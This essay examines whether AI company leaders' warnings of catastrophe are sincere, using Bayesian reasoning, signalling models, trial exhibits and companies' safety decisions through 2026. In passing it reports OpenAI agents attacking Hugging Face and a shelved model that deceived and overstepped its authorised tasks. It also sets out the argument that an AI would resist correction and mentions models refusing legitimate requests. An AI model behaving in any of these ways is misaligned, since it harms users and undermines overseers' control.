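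In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare. According to Axios, he told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' statement. In August he complained that the industry talked too much about extinction, and in September he endorsed Amodei's plan.

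The innocent explanation is that his views changed with the evidence. In 2015 he was reasoning about machines that nobody had built. By May 2025 more than 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT without a catastrophe, which might reassure anyone. The Hugging Face attack was new evidence of danger, and he changed his mind again.

This fits 2026 well but May 2025 badly. The licences Altman had proposed two years earlier were for models above a certain level of capability, and by May 2025 models were closer to that level, whatever ChatGPT's users had experienced. But President Biden's administration, which was interested in restraining AI, had been replaced by President Trump's, which wanted to speed it up. Altman may have been telling each audience what it wanted to hear, or he may have found the arguments for light regulation more convincing once they had become useful to him. We can't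 tell which from his public statements, but either would be a reason not to rely on his judgement of when to slow down.

### Safety work that is really capability work

Self-deception is easier when nobody can tell safety work from ordinary product work. In *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, studied how easily improvements in AI capabilities can be misrepresented as progress on safety.

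Researchers combined the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of general capability, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed it. On many safety tests, including popular ones for truthfulness and for matching human preferences, the more capable models were also the "safer" ones. A company could therefore train a bigger model, do no extra safety work, and report progress on safety. Other tests did not show this pattern. On one that measured knowledge useful for building a weapon, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more.

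A correlation doesn't make a test worthless, because people are better off with a truthful model however it became truthful. But commercial competition would have made models more truthful anyway, so a company can't count the improvement as evidence of caution. The study concerns measurements and doesn't examine motives. A researcher and the executive who pays for a project could both sincerely believe that it serves safety, even when its main effect is a better product.

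Shapira's complaint about "tractability washing" goes further, because even genuine safety research can make the race seem acceptable.

### Kokotajlo and Krueger on the companies' proposals

Kokotajlo makes a similar argument about politics. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk of slowing down diverts political will that might otherwise have been used "to do something good". The public becomes alarmed, the companies offer a plan, and legislators can feel that someone is dealing with the problem. This could happen even if the people behind the plan are sincere.

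Two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours, so there was plenty of political will for the companies to divert. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, welcomed Amodei's appeal but suspected that it might be an attempt to pre-empt regulation just as pressure was building in Congress and among opponents of data centres. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal agency that tests AI models, pointed out that the companies wanted to choose their own evaluators and were not asking for more oversight from that agency. In 2023, campaigners for a halt had made a related complaint that the companies' voluntary safety policies made a moratorium look extreme by comparison.

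Later events partly count against Kokotajlo's view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for laws that would require testing and embedded evaluators and give government the power to block dangerous models. He is unlikely to have asked for these if he were only trying to quiet the public. Nobody has measured whether the September promises had already reduced support for the campaign for a stop.

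The disagreement is also about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and will therefore require an international agreement. He wants a pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He therefore accepts that competition with China could justify continued development, but only after someone has tried to negotiate an end to it.

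Krueger, who also founded a non-profit called Evitable, wants an indefinite international moratorium and rejects pacing as a goal. "We need to stop building more powerful AI now," he said two days after Amodei's essay appeared, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*. Yet he described the companies' calls to slow down as "very, very welcome", while complaining that their plans did not go far or fast enough. He told The Indian Express that he was excited to see more such talk, whereas Kokotajlo thinks it uses up political will.

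His moratorium would solve the two-company game by removing the option to race. Governments, including ones that distrust each other, would have to agree on it and enforce it. The companies can fairly say that this is not in their power, but they could ask governments to do it.

### The case for a careful developer

Amodei defends Anthropic's work by arguing that a careful company does more good at the frontier than outside it. Several organisations can build powerful AI, he argues, so it would still be built if one company withdrew, and the size of the risk depends on how the builders behave. In his view, Anthropic can develop safety techniques for others to copy, publish what it learns about the dangers, press for regulation, and make caution commercially attractive. He calls this a "race to the top".

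His best example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but the only evidence is his recollection. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

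The strategy works best for the leading company, but Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Each better Claude gives OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry. Nobody knows how to weigh the safety practices Anthropic has spread against the speed it has added, so nobody can tell whether it has reduced the overall risk. Amodei says the company's record supports the strategy. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so others bear the risks of a faster race and get little in return.

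Any company that considers itself more careful than the rest can also make this argument. OpenAI's founders used a version of it in 2015, when they feared that Google would dominate AI. Amodei joined OpenAI, then left with several colleagues to start Anthropic, which was meant to be more careful. The two companies are now each other's main rivals.

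## How much a speaker's motive should count

How much a speaker's motive should count depends on whether we can check what the speaker tells us or have to take it on trust. People who treat a financial interest as a refutation of the warning are therefore mistaken, and so are those who treat any mention of money as unfair. All sides of this dispute have argued at length about what the leaders of AI companies want, but they have said much less about how far the answer should change anyone's view of the danger.

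### Arguments that anyone can check

Someone who accepts or rejects a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the case for it, commits the genetic fallacy. In a 1941 essay, the writer C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to one common form of it, in which debaters assume an opponent is wrong and then explain what led him to the error. He named it after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anybody.

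Lewis asked his readers to imagine a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. His friends may suspect wishful thinking, but they have to check his arithmetic to find out whether he is right. His wishes are irrelevant unless they find a mistake, in which case his wishes may explain it.

Part of the case for AI catastrophe can be judged without knowing the motives of the people who make it. As Swoboda and colleagues set it out, the argument begins with the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what we want. King Midas had the same trouble when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food did too. A machine with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, since it can't reach the goal once it is switched off. It might therefore resist correction, and if it were far more intelligent than the people correcting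 it, they might be unable to stop it. Amodei's fortune and Hinton's independence have no bearing on whether these steps are sound.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose own studies find that their pollution is within the law. The studies are self-serving but may still be sound. The entry also discusses the complaint that someone doesn't follow their own advice. A neighbour who never exercises can still be right that you should, and the same applies to someone who builds AI and warns that it is dangerous.

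In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the philosopher David Hitchcock argues that textbooks are too hard on people who bring up motives, because in real disputes they hardly ever offer bias as proof that somebody is wrong. At a public talk in 2005, for example, a Canadian climate scientist showed a slide stating that people with much to lose from a change of policy backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock wrote to suggest that this was a warning to examine the criticism very carefully, and the scientist agreed. Hitchcock considers such warnings legitimate. He also thinks it fair to point out a mismatch between someone's words and deeds, because that person then has to explain the mismatch. By that standard, Sacks was entitled to ask Amodei why he didn't simply slow down.

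But critics of the AI companies sometimes go further than Hitchcock allows. When President Trump called the danger a hoax, he drew a conclusion about the technology from a suspicion about the speakers. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. Someone who learns who is married to whom at Anthropic may then read its research more sceptically than it deserves, even after deciding that the marriage is irrelevant.

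### When we depend on someone's word

Most of us can't check warnings about AI catastrophe for ourselves. We haven't seen the internal tests of an unreleased model, and we can't easily judge an estimate that rests on years of work with such systems. *Fallacies of relevance*, a textbook chapter from Thompson Rivers University, gives a comparable example from a trial. A defence lawyer may ask whether a witness has cheated on her taxes, because the jury has to decide whether to trust her word. The same question would be irrelevant if she had offered an argument that the jurors could assess for themselves.

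The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in *Of Miracles* that testimony is suspect when the witnesses are few, contradict each other, or "have an interest in what they affirm". In *Experts* (2001), a study of how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, Goldman counts sincere bias as well as lying among the reasons for doubt. He cites research by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) on published reports about new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports on work sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% for work sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have picked more promising drugs to study, so bias need not explain the whole gap, but a patient reading one of these reports would want to know who funded the research.

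Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how large the discount should be. Write *D* for "the danger is real" and *W* for "the speaker warns of it". Then

P(*D* | *W*) = P(*W* | *D*) P(*D*) / [P(*W* | *D*) P(*D*) + P(*W* | not *D*) P(not *D*)].

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a speaker who profits from alarm would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Out of 1,000 such situations, the danger is real in 100, and the speaker warns in 90 of them. The speaker also warns in 540 of the other 900. So 90 of the 630 warnings are correct, and a warning should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 14%.

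The second speaker is independent and more reluctant to raise the alarm, warning with probability 0.6 when the danger is real and 0.1 when it is not. If the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 cases, this speaker gives 60 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so a listener who hears a warning should put the probability of real danger at 40%.

The interested speaker is more likely than the independent one to warn us in a real emergency, but we learn less from the warning because we would probably have heard it anyway. The strength of the evidence depends on the probability of a warning if the emergency is real, divided by its probability if there is no emergency. This ratio is 1.5 for the interested speaker and 6 for the independent one.

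Much of the dispute over motives is therefore about the 0.6 figure, the chance that a company leader would sound the alarm without good reason. Andreessen and Sacks think this chance is high. Lovely's finding that most heads of large technology firms play down the danger suggests that alarm isn't an obvious commercial choice. If the figure were 0.3, the same warning would raise the listener's estimate to 25%. If it were 0.9, the warning would leave the estimate at 10%.

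Even then, the listener has no reason to drop below 10% unless the speaker was more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was one. A critic who proves that a warning was pure salesmanship has removed a reason to worry without providing evidence of safety.

The listener's starting estimate also matters. A listener who begins at 0.1% reaches only about 0.6% after hearing the independent speaker, so arguing about motives will hardly affect that listener's view. This fits Hume's view that testimony has to overcome the unlikeliness of what it reports. He thought an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost had "reasoned justly", since nothing in his experience resembled it, even though the prince was wrong. An AI catastrophe would be just as unfamiliar to us, so a careful person could dismiss it for sensible reasons and be mistaken.

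### Witnesses who copy each other

Now suppose both speakers give the warning, and each reached it independently. If the danger is real, they both warn with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If it isn't, they both warn with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The listener should then raise their estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 50%. But if one speaker is only repeating the other, the repetition adds nothing.

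Goldman proves this with the same rule, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. Because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. Even a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time adds no evidence if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong.

A second opinion counts only if the person giving it had some chance of noticing the first person's error. That chance might come from running a separate experiment, or from listening to the first person's reasons, thinking of objections the first person never considered, and finding that the reasons still hold.

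The 1,386 employees who have signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not all form their opinions independently. They work for a handful of companies, read much of the same research, and in some cases chose their employer because they already shared its fears. But many of them also work directly with the models and could have noticed if the fears made no sense, so they aren't simply following others. Their signatures should count for more than one opinion but far fewer than 1,386, and nobody knows how to calculate the number. The same is true of people who dismiss the danger because LeCun does. Goldman adds that a small group whose members think for themselves can outweigh a larger one whose members don't.

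Goldman suggests that a layperson's best guide may be a speaker's past record, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anybody can check later. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, for example, people there will be able to confirm it by looking up. Some AI forecasts can be checked much sooner. By the autumn of 2027, everyone will know whether a swarm of agents has taken over the internet, as Amodei feared one might. But a single forecast that something "might" happen is hard to prove wrong, so judging a forecaster would take many forecasts with probabilities attached. Extinction forecasts are even less suited to building a track record, because nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one.

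### What cheap talk can convey

A warning is easy to make. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it requires no sacrifice from the speaker, whether or not it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such talk can still carry information, but that it carries less as the interests of speaker and listener diverge.

In a simplified version of their model, a danger lies somewhere between 0 and 10, with every level equally likely. A company knows the level of danger but the government doesn't. The government wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, so it would answer a danger of 5 with rules of strictness 5. The company always wants them one point stricter, perhaps because strict rules hurt its rivals, and each side knows what the other wants.

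If the government believed exact figures, the company would add a point to each. The government would expect this and subtract a point, so the company would add two, and soon the figures would mean nothing. But the government can still believe the company when it says only whether the danger is below or above 3. If the government hears "below 3", it sets the rules at 1.5, the average of that range. If it hears "above 3", it sets them at 6.5. A company that knows the danger is 2 would like rules of 3, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, so it tells the truth. One that knows the danger is 5 would like rules of 6, which is closer to 6.5, so it also tells the truth. If the danger is exactly 3, the company wants rules of 4, halfway between the two, and doesn't care which it says.

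A government that knows a company wants somewhat stricter rules than the public does should believe the company when it calls the danger large, but shouldn't put much trust in a precise figure. If the company wanted rules 2.5 or more points too strict, it would say "large" at every level of danger, so the government could learn nothing from its warnings.

Warnings about AI catastrophe may harm the companies that issue them by frightening customers and encouraging people to oppose data centres, as some executives fear. That harm alone doesn't make the warnings convincing, because a sincere company and an insincere one would both suffer it. To tell the two apart, we need to see a company do something that an insincere one would find too damaging.

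### When a delay shows sincerity

The economist Michael Spence described such costly signals in 1973, using the job market as his example. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able ones 1, but employers can't tell them apart, so they offer 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to everyone else. Suppose also that the effort of earning a degree is equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for an able worker and 1.5 for a less able one. Since a degree raises pay by 1, only able workers gain by getting one. Employers can then use degrees to identify able workers, even if the students learned nothing useful.

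A company that delays a product for safety's sake may be sending the same kind of signal. Let *c* be the cost of the delay in lost sales and lost ground. Let *b* be the private gain from looking careful, which might come as goodwill from regulators, customers and recruits. Let *v* be the value that the company itself puts on the lower risk. It delays if

*b* + *v* ≥ *c*.

For an insincere company, *v* is zero, so it delays only if *b* is at least as large as *c*. A delay therefore distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones only if *b* is less than *c*. Suppose the delay costs 100 and a sincere company values the lower risk at 90.

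| Private gain from looking careful (*b*) | Sincere company (*v* = 90) | Insincere company (*v* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95: does not delay | 5: does not delay |
| 30 | 120: delays | 30: does not delay |
| 110 | 200: delays | 110: delays |

The more praise a company gets for delaying, the less the delay reveals about its sincerity. If the private gain from delaying is 30, only the sincere company delays, so observers can tell that it is sincere. If the gain is 110, both companies delay, and the sincere one can't prove itself this way even though it would have delayed for a much smaller reward.

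The case in which *b* is 5 matters just as much. Even the sincere company carries on in that case, so refusing to delay does not show that a company is lying about the danger. It may care a good deal and still think it would lose too much by delaying.

Sacks challenged Amodei and Altman to show their sincerity by slowing down, but he also told them that slowing down would make commercial sense. If he was right, an insincere company would have slowed down too, so slowing down couldn't have shown that they were sincere.

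Clark argues that one company's restraint would not relieve the pressure on the others. If he is right, a delay by Anthropic alone would hardly reduce the risk, and *v* in the inequality would be small even for a terrified company. An agreement among all the companies would raise *v*, because the whole race would slow, and lower *c*, because nobody would lose customers to a rival. A frightened company therefore has good reason to want a pact. But if the agreement cut the cost from 100 to 20, a company that cared only about its reputation would also join, for a private gain of 30. Signing a pact is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than slowing down alone.

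The main practical problem is that outsiders don't know any of the three quantities. A company may exaggerate *c* by announcing that it is delaying a model that wasn't ready or that it lacked the computing power to run. The test also detects lying better than self-deception. Leaders who sincerely dread AI but have persuaded themselves that their own model is safe will see little value in delaying it, so they will behave just as insincere leaders would.

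Even a perfect signal of sincerity would show only that a company believes its warning, and people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs.

### Those who deny the danger

All of this applies equally to reassurances about AI. Several of the best-known accusers would lose money if governments restricted AI, so we should discount their word in the same way.

In the reverse of the earlier example, a speaker who profits from calm says the danger is unreal with probability 0.9 if it is unreal and 0.6 if it is real. A listener who thought the danger had a 10% chance of being real should lower that only to about 7% after hearing this speaker. If the speaker were independent, and would say the same with probability 0.6 if the danger is unreal and 0.1 if it is real, the listener should lower it to about 2%. Someone who ignores Amodei because of his shares but relies on the head of a chip manufacturer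 is discounting only one of two speakers with a financial interest.

Lewis noticed how easily people do this. He wrote that Bulverism tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons", while we have reasons and not causes (quoted in a reader's comment on *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017). He feared that each side would use it against the other until nobody trusted reasoning at all.

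Goldman accepts that both experts in a dispute often have something to gain, but thinks a layperson may still prefer the one with clearly less at stake. In the dispute over AI warnings, that usually favours academics over executives, whichever side the academics are on.

Money isn't the only interest, though, and Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole field, because outsiders find them harder to see. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for grants and recognition may get used to overstating their evidence to outsiders. People who study AI catastrophe and people who study AI's present harms both face that temptation. When everyone in a field shares the bias, asking a second expert from that field won't reveal it.

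## What companies have done, and what it shows about their motives

Outsiders usually have to guess what a company lost and gained by being cautious. In 2026, two unusual disclosures gave them some evidence. A trial made the private papers of OpenAI's founders public, and Anthropic had to tell prospective shareholders what caution might cost them.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He later sued, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying its charitable mission and enriching themselves. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, so it never decided whether the accusation was true. By then the lawyers had put hundreds of emails, texts and diary entries into evidence.

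The exhibits listed by The Verge (2026) include an email that Altman sent Musk in June 2015. Altman proposed a laboratory to build the first general AI and wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement". To limit conflicts of interest, he suggested paying the researchers in a way that didn't depend on what they built. The two men had also been planning a public letter in favour of regulation. Altman wanted to delay it until the laboratory was running, when he thought more people would support it, and Musk agreed to this and the other proposals.

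Altman talked about safety and regulation in private as well as on his blog, but his private email was to Musk, a rich man who feared AI and whose help he wanted. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* describes Musk as sincere about the mission at the time and Altman as playing up to him. Altman could have sent much the same email even if he had cared nothing about safety.

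An exchange from January 2016 is harder to explain away. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told his co-founders that they should share less of their science as they got closer to powerful AI, because somebody unscrupulous might use it to build an unsafe system. In the meantime, he thought, openness was good for recruiting. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI was then presenting itself as a laboratory that would publish its work, so the founders were more worried among themselves than their public image suggested. (Secrecy also suits a business, though OpenAI did not have one yet.)

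By September 2017 the founders were afraid of each other too. They had spent weeks arguing about a for-profit structure when Sutskever wrote, for himself and Brockman, that Musk's terms could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In the same message he told Altman that Altman's reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. Sutskever couldn't tell what drove Altman after working with him for almost two years, so outsiders should be cautious about judging his motives.

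Brockman wrote in his private journal about how he might make a billion dollars, although he testified that the mission had been his first priority. Local News Matters noted that he has since made 30 times that amount. The entries show that he wanted to be rich, but someone can want to be rich and also believe that AI is dangerous.

The founders also needed far more money than donors were likely to give. In 2018 Musk told them that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough to compete with Google: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." How far profit drove OpenAI's change into a commercial company is still disputed, according to WTOP's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). The cost of computing explains why OpenAI took on investors, but not why its leaders needed personal fortunes.

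The trial produced less evidence about Amodei, but it was favorable to him. At a company meeting, Musk called a young researcher, Joshua Achiam, a "jackass" for warning that a race to AGI could be unsafe. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup* recounts that Amodei, who then led a team working on AI safety, helped present Achiam with a trophy of a golden donkey's backside. The gesture required little sacrifice, but Amodei sided with the worried researcher years before he had his own company to promote.

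The testimony was worst for Altman. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a deposition that he had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Two former directors also spoke of concerns about his truthfulness (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026). Murati now runs a rival company, and the jury did not have to decide whether to believe her. If she is right, Altman was willing to mislead a colleague about a safety check, regardless of what he believed about the risk of extinction.

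### Musk's pause letter and his new company

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Thirteen days later, the Future of Life Institute published a letter, with his signature, calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In April the press reported that he had bought thousands of the chips used to train large models.

The terms of the letter make Musk's motives look worse. It called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. xAI had no model in March, and its first, Grok, which came out in November, was weaker than GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. The pause would therefore have held OpenAI back while letting Musk catch up. He gave up nothing by signing and might have gained half a year, so an entirely cynical competitor would have signed too.

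When Musk introduced xAI that July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. His record before 2023 makes it hard to believe he invented the fear. He gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and he gave OpenAI $38 million while it was still a non-profit. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, contrasted the OpenAI gift with xAI's status as a for-profit company.

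Since then xAI has shown no unusual care. It missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework, and in July it released Grok 4 without the safety report that its rivals usually publish. Together with the 2017 quarrel, this suggests that Musk does fear powerful AI, but mainly in other people's hands. If so, he could sign a pause letter sincerely and still not apply its caution to his own company.

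### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to create an AI licensing agency. Eight days later, in London, he said that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He withdrew the threat within two days. In June, *Time* published documents from the European Commission showing that OpenAI had been lobbying to soften the law since the previous year.

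In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI told officials that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though customers might use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have counted a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for authentic human work. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and gave their makers a shorter list of duties.

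A company that cared only about profit would certainly have lobbied like this, but one that feared an AI catastrophe might have done so too. The licences Altman proposed were for models above a certain level of capability, whereas the stricter European drafts would also have covered systems that nobody expected to cause a catastrophe, so he could consistently support the first and oppose the second. The timing looks bad, though, because he asked for strict rules in Washington, where Congress was nowhere near passing any, while his company worked for lighter ones in Brussels, where legislators were about to vote.

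The episode is stronger evidence against the theory that OpenAI wanted regulation to shut out competitors. Heavy European rules would have burdened start-ups more than a company backed by Microsoft, so a firm trying to exclude rivals should have welcomed them. The episode fits better with the second group of critics' complaint that the companies talk about distant catastrophe while resisting rules on the products they already sell.

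### Safety promises since 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and requires stronger safeguards at each higher level. An ASL-2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably, and in no more detail than a web search would. An ASL-3 model could really help someone with basic technical training to make one. Anthropic promised to hold a model back if the safeguards for its level weren't ready.

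The policy had its first test with much money at stake in February 2025. Safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing releases, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at over $61 billion. He ordered more tests, which took nearly a week and showed that the model was less capable than his staff had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays an account by Bloomberg, says he found the delay painful. The decision looks sincere, though the delay was short and the story comes from inside the company. Nobody outside was watching, so Anthropic had little praise to gain at the time.

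Three months later Anthropic broke a different promise. In 2023 it had said it would define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, but in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards without publishing the detailed ASL-4 warning signs it had promised. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The commitment Anthropic dropped concerned a level that no model had reached, and it did apply the ASL-3 safeguards, which cost money and annoyed some customers.

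Anthropic went much further on 24 February 2026, when a new version of the policy removed the commitment to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company's $30 billion funding round took place in the same month. The new version replaced the commitment with regular reports on risk, a list of safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt, and goals that it describes as nonbinding. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

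Kaplan's argument is another case of the prisoner's dilemma, and it may be right. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and for over two years it benefited from a reputation for being willing to stop. It gave up the promise as the models approached the levels at which keeping it would have been most expensive. A promise that a company can rewrite whenever it likes is little evidence of its intentions, and people who joined or invested in Anthropic because of this promise have some reason to feel cheated.

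Its competitors promised less and haven't been more reliable. OpenAI's framework also allows an exception when rivals are careless. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety report about three weeks later. It justified the delay by calling the release experimental.

In the same month that it dropped the pause, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), a district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has warned investors that, however the case ends, customers may delay purchases or stay away.

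This is the clearest example of Anthropic accepting a loss for something it says it believes in. It could have avoided the dispute by agreeing to terms that allowed any lawful use. Refusing probably pleased its staff and some customers, but with the president on the other side, it is hard to see how the company could have expected to gain overall. However, the dispute is about surveillance and weapons, and a company might hold firm on those and still be reckless about building superintelligence.

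Anthropic has partly kept its September 2026 promise to admit embedded evaluators. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks inside the company and reported on 5 November that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years on well-specified tests, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up. The company also says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, though Mowshowitz thinks the access falls short of that.

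McCandlish's reason is plausible, and even someone worried only about safety would not want competitors to speed up. Publishing the report was less of a sacrifice than it may seem. It alarmed people who fear AI, but it came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale, and an investor could welcome the news that Claude was making the company twice as fast.

### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos, announced in April, may have hurt the company's competitive position more than outsiders knew at the time. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

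Critics had heard a similar claim before. OpenAI said in February 2019 that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, then published it in stages over the rest of the year and found no strong evidence of misuse. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Amodei had led the research team that built GPT-2 and that Jack Clark had made the public case for withholding it. The similarity could mean that Amodei and Clark have long been cautious, or that they learned early how much attention caution attracts.

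The danger was much easier to demonstrate with Mythos. By June its first users had found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. That is evidence against the idea that Anthropic made the danger up, but it doesn't show why the company held the model back. A firm that released such a tool to everyone might face ruinous lawsuits. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, also thought that withholding it could in the long run benefit a company preparing to sell shares.

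Most of that publicity came in April, so by May Anthropic had less to gain from waiting. It added about 150 organisations in June, a day after it confidentially filed for its share offering. The expansion fits the gradual release Anthropic had said it would make, though a cynic would connect it to the filing.

In September Anthropic loosened some restrictions. Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) that new versions of its models would intervene 85% less often in questions about medicine or biology, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Customers had complained that the models refused legitimate requests. From outside, the change would look the same whether Anthropic had become better at distinguishing legitimate requests from dangerous ones, which would not reduce safety, or had lowered its standards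 to please customers before the listing.

OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Any company would want to find out what had gone wrong before risking a repeat, if only to avoid being sued, so the pause is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders fear.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of its motives. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive than OpenAI wanted and had trouble staying within the tasks that users authorised. OpenAI found these faults itself, before any customer could complain, and gave up a product it had already built.

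But an insincere company might also have shelved the model, because businesses do not want to buy software that deceives them. OpenAI also lost only weeks rather than a year, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a release. It would be better evidence that the company fears AI if the model had been dangerous but customers had still wanted to use it.

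### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining from November to January to improve the next model's security and alignment. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if he wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research on making future models more capable.

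The company has put people and money into safety and security work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety, security and similar work, that more than 100 others would follow, and that the company had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google did not wait, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI's leaders answered the essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Their proposal did not oblige them to delay anything that day.

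The AI Futures Project modelled how long Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland reported a median of only two to three days, which he thought slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run while the rest of its research went on. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day waiting period while AI took over more of the research, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland's group thinks would postpone automation by about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work.

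These are medians of very uncertain forecasts about machines that don't exist. They also measure only time. Nobody has estimated the benefit if Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop spies from stealing a dangerous model, or to make the next Claude more trustworthy. Either use could make the delay worth more than two or three days.

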